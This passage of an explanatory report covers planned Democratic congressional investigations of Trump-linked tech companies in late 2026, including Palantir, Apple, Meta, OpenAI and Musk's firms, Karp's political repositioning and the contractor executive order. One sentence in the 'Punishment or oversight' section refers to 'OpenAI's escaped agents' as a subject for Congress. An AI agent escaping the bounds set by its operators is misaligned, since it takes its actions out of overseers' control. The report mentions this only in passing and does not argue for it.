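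Trump could sue to block a subpoena for any surviving copies, claiming executive privilege or relying on *Mazars*. Democrats could answer that Musk no longer worked for the government and that Trump had shared his questions with a private company's chatbot. That makes the conversation look less like a confidential discussion with advisers, but a court would still have to decide. If Trump gave Grok classified details of the operation, the executive branch might also refuse to let most committee staff see those parts of SpaceXAI's copies.

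### Military contracts and safety tests

Some lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies without saying what they want from the companies. On election night, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on X about the forests needed to print the subpoenas. Lau and colleagues note that he was replying to a user who had suggested "televised trials" of technology executives. He named no company or record. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker has a separate category for AI companies, but a statement like Markey's gives them little idea of what to prepare.

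*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that Congress will ask how companies test models before release and monitor them afterward, how the military uses AI in planning, and whether developers' relationships with the Pentagon affected its purchases. These forecasts fit the concerns in the Grok letter, though firms like WilmerHale sell help with investigations.

The most useful records on military AI would be the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, especially any terms limiting how the Pentagon may use their models. Classification could keep many details from the public and from staff without clearances. A committee could start with the unclassified terms, then ask another committee with access to classified material to examine particular operations.

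WilmerHale also advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress. Casar and his colleagues raised a possible mismatch at OpenAI. They wrote that in February 2026 the company released a model that it rated high-risk for cybersecurity, but without certain safeguards prescribed by its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reasoned that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model could not act independently for long periods, but that same month it acknowledged lacking robust tests of this ability. The internal papers behind the release would show what evidence OpenAI had at the time for its decision.

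## The first named targets, October 30 to November 10, 2026

Four days before the midterms, Democrats were threatening to investigate whole industries that had courted Trump. A week later, The Washington Post named Apple, Meta and Elon Musk's companies as early targets, citing two unnamed people. The Post quoted no lawmaker who confirmed the list.

### From industries to companies

In his Axios article of October 30, Basu grouped the likely targets by their dealings with Trump. He listed AI companies, ballroom donors, companies the government had bought stakes in, oil producers, media companies and law firms. Nine large law firms had promised Trump concessions and free legal work worth $940 million. Basu named few executives, but he gave Musk more space than anyone else.

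Part of that space went to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's SpaceX. Musk had ordered restrictions that disrupted the Ukrainian military's communications, and Democrats wanted records of his contacts with Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin. On X, Musk answered the reports of an investigation with "Live by the sword, die by the sword" and said he would find out who was pulling the strings.

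Some companies had already been named. *Will business leaders face a backlash after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) summarized an October 26 Post report that Palantir, OpenAI and Meta expected a Democratic Congress to examine their dealings with Trump. That report described what companies feared, which is weaker evidence than a committee's own plans.

The election-night statements were heated but added little detail. Robert Garcia named nobody in his "LAWYER UP" statement. He also promised to take on "corporate corruption", alongside the Trump family, immigration enforcement and the Epstein files, according to Le Mahieu's *Soros-Linked Dark Money Group Hands Democrats Hit List*, an article in the conservative Daily Wire. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would have to "plant new forests" for the paper. Most of the other lawmakers whose posts Gooding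 collected threatened immigration officials. Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois, for example, told several of them to clear their schedules.

In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley", who he said were digging bunkers for themselves while warning that their AI might cause human extinction. The Post treated this as a sign that investigating the industry would be a priority, but the quoted line criticizes technology leaders without mentioning an investigation. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, promised in similarly general terms to take on corporations and billionaires.

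### What the Post reported

Verma's November 6 article was the first to link the named targets to specific subjects of inquiry. The two people said House Democrats wanted to examine Apple's hosting of apps connected with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Meta's nondisclosure agreements with local governments, and Trump's use of Grok before the Venezuela operation.

Verma based the article on interviews with five unnamed people, a mix of congressional staffers, lobbyists, venture capitalists and lawyers, and on recordings of meetings that the Post reviewed. He also quotes two lawyers by name, but not on the choice of targets. Two of the unnamed people identified the companies. The article describes them only as familiar with the plans, so they could be staffers helping to write the plans or lobbyists who had heard about them. The article also gets Garcia's first name wrong, calling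 him Ronald, but this doesn't affect the rest.

Other evidence supports two of the three subjects. In September, Jamie Raskin had written to Meta about its agreements, and in October he and Garcia had asked Trump about Grok. But Raskin told The Washington Sun that his staff was reviewing its opportunities and that "we're not targeting particular corporations", according to Raw Story's *Mass CEO resignations eyed as plan hatched to haul corporate titans* (2026). The Sun published that remark on November 5, a day before the Post's list. Both reports could be accurate if the targets came from another committee, or if Raskin meant only that he hadn't made a final choice.

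### The Apple inquiry

Apple is the least documented of the three. Verma says only that lawmakers are looking at the company's "hosting of tracking apps" used by ICE. He doesn't name the apps, and Apple did not immediately respond to the Post.

Read literally, the clause refers to software that ICE agents use to find or identify people. Agents have had a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify since 2025, but the article does not link it to the inquiry. A committee interested in such tools would want to know which apps Apple distributes for the agency, what data they collect, and whether Apple applied its usual privacy rules to them. The agency and its software suppliers probably hold more of the relevant records than Apple does.

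The wording also recalls a better-known dispute about apps that track ICE. ICEBlock, an iPhone app released in April 2025, let people report sightings of ICE officers to other users nearby. Apple removed it from the App Store on October 2, 2025. Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, said the Justice Department had demanded the removal. Apple said law enforcement had told it about safety risks. The app's creator, Joshua Aaron, sued Bondi and other officials that December, arguing that they had violated his right to free speech by pressuring Apple.

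Apple has a reasonable defense of the removal. A gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas a week earlier, and the FBI said he had searched for apps that track the agency's officers. Apple could have concluded on its own that ICEBlock was dangerous. Its messages with the Justice Department, and its internal emails from the hours before the removal, would show whether it made that judgment or gave in to a demand.

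If the Post's sources meant this dispute, Democrats would be repeating Jim Jordan's 2023 investigation of government pressure with the parties reversed. An ICEBlock inquiry would cover one app, one department and a few days of correspondence, so Apple could respond much faster than Meta did to Jordan. Republicans who supported Jordan's subpoenas would also find it hard to call the subject illegitimate.

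An inquiry into ICEBlock would probably reveal little about whether Apple bought favors. Apple removed the app for the administration, but a committee would need other records to connect the removal to tariff relief or any other benefit.

### Asking companies for what agencies withhold

On November 9, the television network MS NOW reported why Democrats would start with companies. Its four unnamed sources expected Trump and his appointees to refuse most subpoenas, according to Raw Story's *Clever end-run around Trump’s looming subpoena defiance outlined by Dems* (2026). The Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute an official for contempt, and the government could pay any fines a court imposed. But companies, law firms and former officials have copies of much of the evidence and are more likely to comply.

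Democrats had been working on this approach for months. Axios' *Dems plan probes into companies, colleges that cooperated with Trump* (2026) reported in March that Democrats expected officials to invoke executive privilege "at every turn", but that companies and private citizens could not invoke it. Semafor's *Democrats plan to investigate Trump through corporate America* gave a similar account in June. In August The Jerusalem Post cited four people who said senior Democrats preferred investigating companies to an immediate impeachment attempt. Lawmakers had also started writing to companies, and King & Spalding counted more than 30 letters to drug manufacturers about their pricing agreements with the administration.

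Jamie Bair, who heads the congressional investigations practice at the law firm Crowell & Moring, gave the Post a practical argument for the strategy. He predicted that the administration would not answer letters, while companies would receive more detailed letters and be more likely to reply, revealing their dealings with officials. Bair's firm earns money from such inquiries, but the technology companies' response to Jordan in 2023 supports his prediction.

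A September report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, supports the other half of the argument. GAO was examining DOGE's work inside six federal agencies, and all six resisted GAO's questions in some way, according to Raw Story's *Democrats' plans to investigate Trump could hit a wall nobody expected* (2026), which summarized a Wired article. None would identify the DOGE staff it had hosted, not even the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where several of the names were already public. The bureau accused GAO of bias and called the report misleading.

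The agencies would not share even basic information with an auditor, though this doesn't prove that they destroyed or lost any records. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon said the Commerce Department had also refused to cooperate with a GAO investigation of AI-related export controls. A subpoena is stronger than an auditor's request, but Emily Berman, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Wired that contempt no longer carries much embarrassment. Congress has held attorneys general in contempt three times since 2012, with little effect. It could also withhold money from agencies or delay nominations in the Senate, but Berman concluded that there are no good options.

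Companies can fill only some of these gaps.

| What an agency might withhold | Where else a committee could look | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Names of DOGE staff | Musk's companies, for employees who joined | Staff who came from elsewhere |
| Handling of AI chip exports | Chipmakers' applications and emails | Officials' reasons for a decision |
| Contacts with Apple about ICEBlock | Apple's messages and call notes | Discussions inside the Justice Department |
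| Lobbying for pardons, contracts or antitrust relief | Clients' invoices and emails | Whether the lobbying changed the decision |

MS NOW's sources considered the last of these one of the most promising subjects. Clients have reportedly paid lawyers close to Trump millions of dollars to lobby for them. A client could try to withhold legal advice as privileged, but courts seldom treat the size of a fee as privileged, and lobbying an official is not legal advice. A client's email explaining what it expected for its money could reveal more than anything in the agency's files, though it would show only what the client hoped to get.

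The administration can interfere with this route, and Democrats are too confident if they think otherwise. The Justice Department could protect a friendly executive as easily as an official, Trump could sue again over records he considers his own, and the White House's November order on federal contractors may give some companies a reason to refuse. Foreign companies are a separate problem, and Semafor noted that businesses in the Middle East might not respond easily. The strategy works best with an American company that wants good relations with both parties and holds documents that embarrass an agency more than the company.

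### Lawyers, lobbyists and start-ups prepare

Raw Story's *‘People are terrified’* (2026) cites an MS NOW report from two days after the election that many large companies doubted Trump would protect them. The same day, according to the Post, lawyers briefed executives in a private online meeting. One lawyer said a congressional investigation requires different skills from a lawsuit. He noted that Garcia and others had paired their warnings with Instagram posts shared thousands of times, and he expected far more publicity than past inquiries had attracted. He also told clients to watch the House and Senate committees on foreign affairs because people close to the administration had done so much business with foreign governments.

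Daniel Suleiman, a former Justice Department official at the law firm Covington & Burling, expected subpoenas for companies' internal communications as well as their messages with officials. He advised clients who thought they might be targets to contact committee staff first. This makes sense for a company with a manageable problem, which may be able to narrow a demand before a chair announces it, but it could draw attention to a company that staff had not thought about. Many companies took the advice, and a senior congressional aide told MS NOW of holding 15 meetings with corporate lawyers in 72 hours.

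Two of the Post's sources said several law firms had prepared pitches to become Musk's personal counsel. The sources expected him to receive a barrage of subpoenas. The work would be lucrative and very visible, and it was unclear whether his existing lawyers could handle it. Robert Kelner, Suleiman's colleague at Covington, said his firm had been warning clients all year that "winter is coming".

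Venture capitalists advised start-ups to finish raising money before the end of 2026, worried that investors might hold back once executives were called to hearings or that the Pentagon might cut its spending plans. The Post attributed this to one person, so it may describe a few cautious investors rather than a general rush. The advice would be most useful to young military technology companies that depend on both venture capital and Pentagon orders.

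Other companies hired lobbyists with Democratic connections. As Basu described it, these companies need to rebuild relations with Democrats without provoking a president who still controls contracts, tariffs and regulators. Lobbyists were still trying to do both in late November, according to Raw Story's *Trump's corporate allies are digging an escape tunnel* (2026).

When House committees asked staff for plans for their first 100 days, the senior aide told MS NOW, "everybody turned in 15 years worth of work". On November 12 The New York Times reported that Democrats had told more than 60 companies, individuals and agencies that they might face investigation over cuts to scientific research, weaker environmental rules and the administration's unusual business deals (Political Wire, *Democrats Put Targets On Notice*, 2026). The committees probably can't investigate that many properly in two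 years.

### The Groundwork memo

The longest list came from outside Congress. In October, Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank led by former aides to Joe Biden and to Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, began circulating a dossier of about 180 pages. In it, the group proposes investigating hundreds of companies and executives, including Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX and, outside the technology industry, McDonald's and the airline JetBlue.

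The dossier's "high-value" targets are companies that donated to the Trump administration or have close ties to it and that, according to public reports, received "some benefit or special treatment". Le Mahieu calculated that the companies in the dossier make up about 40% of the S&P 500 by value. The list is narrower than that figure suggests, because a few very large technology companies account for much of the index. Still, the figure does show that the criteria exclude little, since almost any company of that size has some connection to the government and has benefited from some decision.

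Groundwork wants more than documents. Its head, Lindsay Owens, spoke of "resignations of major CEOs", public hearings and repayments to consumers. Her colleague Alex Jacquez argued that voters cared less about Trump's controversies than about the companies they blame for high prices. The proposed hearings therefore cover not only AI but also landlords' fees, credit card pricing and grocery chains' use of shoppers' data.

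The dossier's influence is disputed. The Washington Sun reported that Warren, Democratic leaders and members of House Judiciary and Oversight had been reviewing it, and Politico reported that dozens of congressional offices had asked to meet the team behind it. But a Democratic aide on House Judiciary told Semafor it was "one of many" and said, "We all get a lot of emails", according to Fox News' *Progressive group’s 182-page blueprint maps out potential Dem investigations into Trump* (2026). Once the dossier became public, the aide had a reason to play it down. Until a committee adopts some of its proposals, the dossier is best read as lobbying.

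### Punishment or oversight

Republicans say that Democrats want to punish executives for supporting Trump. Attorney General Todd Blanche told CNN on November 8 that Democrats were going after private companies that "happen to have made investments in this country", and said, "That is not oversight." The next day, White House counsel Will Scharf sent Garcia a letter quoting "LAWYER UP" and citing remarks by Markey and others. Scharf wrote that the administration would not submit to unlawful process motivated by "animus, pettiness, hatred", as Skinner reported.

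The critics' best evidence comes from Democrats. Months before the election, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona said his party would break up companies that had merged under Trump and predicted that their chief executives would probably lose their jobs, according to Semafor's *Democrats weigh how harshly to go after firms courted by Trump*. He announced the penalty before any investigation had established wrongdoing. The Groundwork dossier tells committees to pursue donors to Trump's campaign, inauguration, library and ballroom. An unnamed Democratic Senate staffer who had not seen the dossier told Fox News that the new majorities planned to focus only on Trump's allies and donors. A Democratic technology lobbyist called the dossier "a McCarthy-style list of companies to haul before the camera".

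Democrats reply that they are examining what companies gave and what they received. Molly Claflin, in an MS NOW article that Mathis summarized, gave the examples of Chevron, which gained rights to Venezuelan oil after giving millions of dollars to Trump's projects, and R. J. Reynolds, which made similar donations before the government lifted restrictions on vaping. She placed such inquiries in a long tradition of examining big businesses to uncover government corruption. A committee investigating whether companies bought favors with donations has to look at donors.

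Garcia's stated interests go beyond Trump's supporters. He told Semafor he also wanted to examine companies that were "not really focusing on affordability". Greg Casar sent letters about AI security to Anthropic as well as OpenAI, although Anthropic's chief executive had opposed Trump's election in 2024. Meta's nondisclosure agreements and OpenAI's escaped agents would be reasonable subjects for Congress no matter who had won the presidency. An inquiry that starts with a donor list and then looks for a subject is harder to defend, and both kinds of inquiry are under discussion.

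The courts are unlikely to settle the argument, because they rarely examine lawmakers' motives. Committees could answer much of the criticism through their choice of targets. If they investigated a benefit such as a tariff exemption, they could send the same questions to every company that received one, including those that gave nothing to Trump. The answers would also show whether donors did better than non-donors.

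Some Democrats want fewer investigations, for different reasons. Jim Kessler of Third Way, a centrist group, advised his party to choose "Big targets. Fewer targets. Go deep." Centrists fear a return to what they consider the Biden administration's hostility to business. Pramila Jayapal of Washington, a progressive, did not object to confronting companies but doubted that Congress could handle a hundred antimonopoly investigations. She suggested starting with three of the worst. Pete Aguilar of California, the third-ranking House Democrat, said Democrats had to divide their time between oversight and their plans to lower the cost of living.

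Juleanna Glover, a former aide to Vice President Dick Cheney who now opposes Trump and has advised Musk, made a broader plea for restraint. According to an August article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), she spent the summer of 2020 urging Biden's campaign to call Musk, who had begun complaining about Biden online, but nobody called him. She now wants Democrats to leave the other technology giants alone and spend their limited time on easier targets, such as cryptocurrency scammers and insider traders. One phone call might not have changed Musk's politics, and Glover makes her living advising chief executives. But her concern about limited time is close to Jayapal's, and the committees will have to choose among 15 years' worth of plans because the term lasts only two years.

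## Alex Karp and other executives change course, November 2026

Eight days after the midterms, Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told Politico's Playbook newsletter that he had been a Democrat all his life. He had given $1 million each to MAGA Inc. and Trump's second inauguration. His company sells data analysis software to the Pentagon and ICE. Two days before the interview appeared, former Democratic senator Jon Tester confirmed he was now advising Palantir. Many other technology executives with ties to Trump said little about the election.

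### The interview of November 11

Karp used the word "progressive" eight times in the interview, according to *Eyes roll as 'anti-woke' CEO 'backpedals' on Trump to declare himself Dem* (Hilden, 2026). He said he grew up in a "far left environment" and called all of Palantir's products "essentially progressive". He also said Democrats had "absolutely" corrected enough to win back his support in 2028.

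Pequeño (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Says He Is Open To Backing Democrats*, reports that Karp would not back a member of the Democratic Socialists of America. Mullick (2026), in *Palantir CEO Karp open to backing democrats in 2028*, reports that he objected to the group's positions on Jewish people and Black Americans, and that he did not endorse anyone. That exclusion could rule out Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who has long been associated with the group and is often mentioned as a possible candidate.

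Karp called the Republican losses a "referendum" on "economic justice" and said many Republicans wrongly believe that capitalism solves every problem. After Trump told *60 Minutes* that his deportation crackdown may have been "too tough", Karp said he was glad Trump was saying "in public now what I've been saying in private".

Hilden attributes the phrase "kinda went too far" to Karp, but the longer quotation in Ecarma's *Palantir rebrands as "progressive"* (2026) shows that Karp was paraphrasing Trump. Karp agreed with a criticism Trump had already made of his own policy and added none himself.

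### Karp's record as a Democrat

Karp's claim to be a Democrat has some support. His biographer, Michael Steinberger, said Karp grew up in a "very left-wing household" in Philadelphia, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Karp donated to Joe Biden and later supported Kamala Harris. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, The New York Times found his enthusiasm for Trump "befuddling" for that reason. The group argues that Karp was never on the left and has only become more comfortable showing his views. That argument undermines his claim to be a progressive more than his claim to be a Democrat, since many of Biden's donors were not on the left either.

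He also described himself this way before the election. Fortune (2026) reported in April that he called himself a Democrat but had said he would disown the party if its progressive wing took over. In June he told CNBC he was a "card-carrying progressive", according to Gizmodo. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Karp defines "progressive" in his own way. He may do so, since in 2025 he called his "extreme skepticism" about immigration a progressive position.

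Karp's interest in economic justice also predates the Democratic victory. In June he said executives who brag about cutting jobs with AI might as well "sign up for the Bernie Sanders manifesto" (Fore, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says executives who brag about their AI cuts*). He also predicted that full nationalization of the largest AI companies would become the left's mainstream position. But these remarks seem at least as much a warning to other executives about a backlash as an expression of sympathy for workers.

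Most of the evidence on the other side comes from Karp's own words. In February 2025 he called Trump "brilliant" at rejecting conventional thinking, according to Bellack's *Alex Karp's post-election damage control* (2026). On November 3, 2025, he said Palantir "was really the first company to be completely anti-woke", according to Paoli's *Palantir CEO celebrates 'anti-woke' playbook and 'cultus' winning strategy* (2025). He had also called the Democratic Party "totally irresponsible".

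That winter, interviewers often asked Karp whether he had gone from progressive to Trump supporter. Semafor's *Is Alex Karp for real?* describes his usual answer as a forceful monologue about protecting the border, the hypocrisy of the far left, and Israel. By November 2026 he was answering much the same question by stressing his lifelong membership in the party.

In April 2026, less than seven months before the election, Karp's company, Palantir, posted a 22-point manifesto on X, presented as a summary of *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book he co-wrote. The manifesto called for universal national service and AI weapons, and regretted the postwar "neutering" of Germany and Japan. It also contrasted cultures that had produced "vital advances" with others it called "dysfunctional and regressive" (Zhang, 2026, *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is "Progressive" Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto*).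 Some Democrats also favor a stronger military or national service, but the ranking of cultures is much harder to describe as progressive.

### Palantir's work for ICE and the military

Palantir has worked for ICE since 2011, when Barack Obama was president. In April 2025 the agency agreed to pay it another $30 million, without competing bids, to build ImmigrationOS, a platform that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. The platform was meant to give ICE "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements, according to NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025). Thirteen former employees wrote in a protest letter that they had joined the company believing in a code of conduct under which its software should protect the vulnerable.

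The $30 million award covers only part of Palantir's immigration work. Another Palantir product, ELITE, also helps the Department of Homeland Security track and deport immigrants, Ecarma wrote. Still, the company's military work is worth far more. In the summer of 2025, the Army signed an agreement with Palantir that combined many existing contracts and is worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Palantir's software also runs the Pentagon's Maven system, which helps personnel analyze potential targets.

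Karp could defend the phrase "essentially progressive" by noting that health officials used Palantir's software to distribute COVID-19 vaccines and that Ukraine's military uses it against Russia. But general-purpose software is not progressive in itself, and Palantir built ImmigrationOS specifically for deportations. Karp's claim that he objected in private would be more persuasive if the company had turned down some of the deportation work.

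The April 2025 award came a few months after Karp's gift to the inauguration, so a committee would probably ask whether the two were connected. ICE had used Palantir's case management software for more than a decade, so it had an ordinary reason to hire the company again. The agency's written justification for skipping competition, and any White House messages about the award, would be better evidence than the dates.

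### Karp's claim that he gives equally

Karp told Politico, "My giving is equal Democrat, Republican." He also mentioned "things I'm not gonna disclose" and gave no figures. His known gifts to MAGA Inc. in 2024 and to the January 2025 inauguration total $2 million, so he would have to have given Democrats at least that much for his claim to be true.

He could have done so through super PACs. The Federal Election Commission publishes the donor's name, the date and the amount of larger gifts to candidates, parties, super PACs and inaugural committees, so anyone can check that part of the claim. Politically active nonprofits generally do not have to name their donors, so if Karp is counting gifts to them, only he or the recipients can show that the total is equal.

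An anonymous database called "Palantir Payroll" lists nearly $7 million in donations linked to the company, according to The Jersey Vindicator. Recipients include Trump, Harris, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries. Five people, including Karp, gave about 85% of the employees' contributions. The database shows that money from Palantir's staff went to both parties, but not that Karp divided his own donations evenly.

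The White House ballroom makes Karp's donations harder to count. Politico wrote that he had donated to it, but the White House's October 2025 donor list included Palantir and not Karp. Election filings do not include ballroom gifts, whether from a person or a company. If Palantir paid, Karp could truthfully leave the gift out of his personal total, although Trump would presumably still have credited him for it.

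Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Reject Palantir Donations, Citing Surveillance* (2026) reported in April that several Democrats had returned or redirected Palantir contributions because of the company's immigration work. Donations alone were therefore unlikely to repair its relations with the party.

### Jon Tester's job

Tester represented Montana in the Senate for 18 years and lost his seat in 2024. NPR first reported his new job with Palantir on November 9, in Garrett's *Palantir hires a former Democratic senator as it faces scrutiny* (2026), and Tester confirmed it the same day. Lloyd's *Former U.S. Sen. Jon Tester takes advisory role with Palantir* (2026) reports that he described the job as consulting and declined to say how much Palantir pays him. He said he saw "an opportunity to set the record straight" and that most of the people he had met at the company were libertarian and cared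 about privacy.

Common Dreams' *Ex-Democratic Sen. Jon Tester Joins Palantir as Tech Giant Faces Probe* (2026) reported that defense alongside ICE's use of the software to find people to deport and compile dossiers on activists. Tester campaigned for the Senate in 2006 on repealing the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks. That record on privacy makes him a more credible defender than most former senators would be, and probably a more valuable one to Palantir. Raw Story's *Backlash erupts as ex-Dem senator makes 'depressing' move to Trump-tied tech giant* (2026) quotes a journalist who called him "a corrupt windbag".

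Tester also knows how Congress pays for weapons and software, having chaired the Senate subcommittee on defense spending for most of his last four years in office. Federal law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years, and Tester's ban expires on January 3, 2027, the day Democrats take over. Until then he can advise Palantir on how to answer a committee but cannot approach lawmakers on the company's behalf. He has not announced plans to lobby after that.

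Tester had already started helping in public. Bellack, who watched the video of Karp's interview, described Tester sitting at a small table with Karp and the reporter.

Palantir began hiring well-connected Democrats months before the election. *Palantir Goes on a Democratic Lobbyist Hiring Spree* (Shaw, 2026) reports that by June the company had taken on another former Democratic senator, Mark Begich of Alaska, and lobbyists close to Jeffries, including his former chief of staff. One of Palantir's Democratic lobbyists told NOTUS that people in Washington had been reading "a kind of half story" about the company.

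### Why Karp changed his message

Critics think Karp wants protection from investigations. The timing supports their view, since he spoke a week after Democrats won and two days after news of Tester's hiring. Palantir had reasons to worry well before that. In June 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and Ocasio-Cortez wrote to the company about reports that it was helping the government compile Americans' data. Their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), warned that a master database of taxpayer records might violate privacy laws.

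But a committee is unlikely to drop a demand for ICE contracts just because the chief executive called himself progressive in an interview, and investigators can now also ask for evidence of the private objections he claimed. Political Wire's *The Tech Executives Flip-Flopping On Trump* (2026) quotes David Graham of The Atlantic, who wrote that companies' preparations for a post-Trump moment "are making them look foolish".

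Another explanation is that Karp returned to views he already held. His support for Biden and Harris, and his remarks in June about AI and jobs, are the best evidence for this. He might have agreed with Trump on defense and the border while disagreeing on economics, as many voters do. The June remarks are weaker evidence because Palantir was hiring Democratic lobbyists at about the same time, when politicians and executives could already see that Democrats might win.

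Hiring Tester may also have been routine for Palantir, as a contractor dealing with whoever holds power. The company has worked for both parties' administrations and describes itself as nonpartisan, according to MPR News' *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era* (2025). Former Republican representative Mike Gallagher started work as head of its defense business in June 2024, when Biden was president, according to Axios' *Palantir hires China hawk Mike Gallagher* (2024). But routine contractors don't publish manifestos about superior cultures or boast of being "anti-woke", and Karp himself made the company's politics an issue.

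Ordinary dealing best explains Palantir's behavior, given its long record of contracts and hires, but the election and the prospect of subpoenas better explain the timing of Karp's remarks. The explanations can overlap, because a man who holds some Democratic views has a reason to emphasize them when Democrats win. Several records could help distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would weaken it |
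|---|---|---|
| Protection from investigations | Planning emails that link Tester's hiring or the interview to expected subpoenas | An agreement with Tester from before Democrats looked likely to win |
| Return to older views | Messages to officials opposing the deportation crackdown; gifts to Democrats in 2025 | No objections or comparable gifts before 2026 |
| Ordinary dealing | Similar outreach before earlier changes of power | Political gifts or messages with no business purpose |

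A committee could more easily justify a subpoena for messages to officials about ImmigrationOS than for emails about Karp's personal politics, because Congress funds and regulates immigration enforcement. If Karp objected to officials in writing, those messages would show when he did so and whether he asked for any change in how ICE used the software. The subpoena may not turn up any objections if he complained only to friends.

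### The revolt within the industry

On November 9, The Washington Post reported that Trump's technology allies faced a revolt within their own industry. Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes the Post as reporting that "some tech leaders" were plotting "a dramatic shift in strategy". The Post contrasted this with two years of extraordinary access to Trump, when Musk and the venture capitalist David Sacks took formal roles in his administration.

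The Post linked the Democratic victories partly to anger over data centers and fear of AI. Executives therefore have more to worry about than subpoenas. Hearings can embarrass a company, but a moratorium or a state law against data centers could stop it from building them. That may explain why companies such as Amazon offered concessions on local secrecy before the election, while executives mostly changed how they talk about Trump afterward.

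Technology and defense companies were already rushing to court Democrats by October 26, before the vote, according to Raw Story's *Panicked phone calls fly from Trump's corporate allies after 'cardinal sin'* (2026). Basu reported that some companies that had funded the ballroom or dismantled diversity programs had begun to push back against the administration. They were preparing for a likely Democratic win, as companies with Republican opponents might have done in 2024.

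Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reported on November 13 that Mark Zuckerberg had yet to address the results inside Meta. A worker at another AI company said its leadership had "been pretty silent on Slack". MIT Technology Review argued that most companies support both parties because their projects have to outlast any one administration, and that the largest technology companies had forgotten this. The argument is persuasive for data centers, which can take years to connect to the grid, though the companies may have judged that two years of light regulation were worth the risk.

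News outlets soon described a general move to the left. Passantino (2026), in *Big Tech's Left Turn*, asked whether anyone would believe the executives who were "suddenly changing their tune". Conzett (2026), in *Musk, Zuckerberg, Karp*, described the three men as turning further away from Trump. Tangermann (2026), in *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords*, noted that many of the industry's voices, unlike Karp, had been unusually quiet since the election. An executive may stay silent because he has broken with Trump or because his lawyers have told him to. Karp's own statements go much further than silence or a change of tone.

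### Musk's threat of retaliation

Basu called Musk's "Live by the sword" post in October a threat of retaliation against Democrats preparing to investigate him. Musk did not say what he would do. He could pay for advertising against committee members in 2028 or campaign against them on X, and either would normally be legal.

The threat looked less frightening after Republicans lost both chambers despite Musk's money. He could still do a lot of damage in a single primary or a close Senate race, where his money would not have to overcome a national swing. But Democrats have little reason to spare him, because attacking Musk is popular with many of their voters.

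Musk then seemed to tone down his political posts. Hilden, citing Forbes, wrote that he began deleting posts that promoted Republicans within hours of the defeat, including one telling followers to "vote red". Forbes relied on Grok to confirm at least one deletion, which is weak evidence. Over the following week, his posts were more often about his companies' products. He did not follow Karp toward the Democrats, however, and responded to Karp's interview with a scowling emoji, according to Ecarma.

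Deleting a public post does little to hide it, since other users keep copies. Executives who deleted private messages with Trump or his aides would face far more risk under the law on destroying records.

### A president who still controls contracts and tariffs

Democrats can start issuing subpoenas in early 2027, but Trump can reward or punish a company until January 20, 2029. The government can usually cancel federal contracts for its own convenience. The president can also grant or withdraw tariff exemptions, and his appointees decide which mergers to challenge and which investigations to pursue. Democrats could try to cut off money for a particular contract, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

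Palantir is badly exposed to this imbalance. In 2024 the US government provided about $1.2 billion of its $2.9 billion in revenue. Its share price has more than doubled since Trump's second term began, as Pequeño noted, so investors would quickly notice a lost contract. A company with few federal customers might still need a tariff exemption or a favorable regulatory decision. Executives also remember Trump's threat to Musk's contracts and his attack on Intel's chief executive.

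Curi (2026), in *MAGA figures hope Jensen Huang's spy scandal finally breaks Trump's embrace*, reported that prominent conservative supporters of Trump were using the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive to press the president to abandon the technology industry. An executive who publicly joined the Democrats would strengthen their argument that the industry had never been loyal.

This helps explain Karp's interview. He offered to support a Democrat in 2028, when the Constitution bars Trump from running again. He criticized Republican economic ideas but not Trump's tariffs or tax cuts. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, came up, Karp said he resisted such questions because "we are not a political organization". Hegseth's department is one of Palantir's most important customers.

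## The White House and the Justice Department respond, November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress and to withhold anything the White House considers privileged. That month, the White House counsel and a US attorney in Texas warned leading Democrats that some of their planned investigations might be crimes. The order is the more serious obstacle to those investigations, because companies that disobey it could lose valuable contracts, while the Constitution protects lawmakers from prosecution for nearly all their committee work.

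### What the order requires

The White House posted *Protecting the Executive’s Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026) online at about 9:30 on a Friday night. Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14438. Four days earlier, White House counsel Will Scharf had told federal agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). The order extends similar control to private companies, which Democrats had expected to be easier to get information from than the agencies.

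The order covers "all federal contractors" and any subcontractor working on a federal contract. ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Government count of roughly 100,000 contractors.

A contractor must immediately notify the White House and its contracting agency of any "pending or future" congressional request about its communications or work with the executive branch. "Request" covers much more than subpoenas and seems to include a letter from a single member of the minority. The clause does not exempt requests from Republicans.

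The contractor must also obey instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged, and it has no say in that decision. It must coordinate with both on "appropriate responses" to Congress and is responsible for its subcontractors' compliance.

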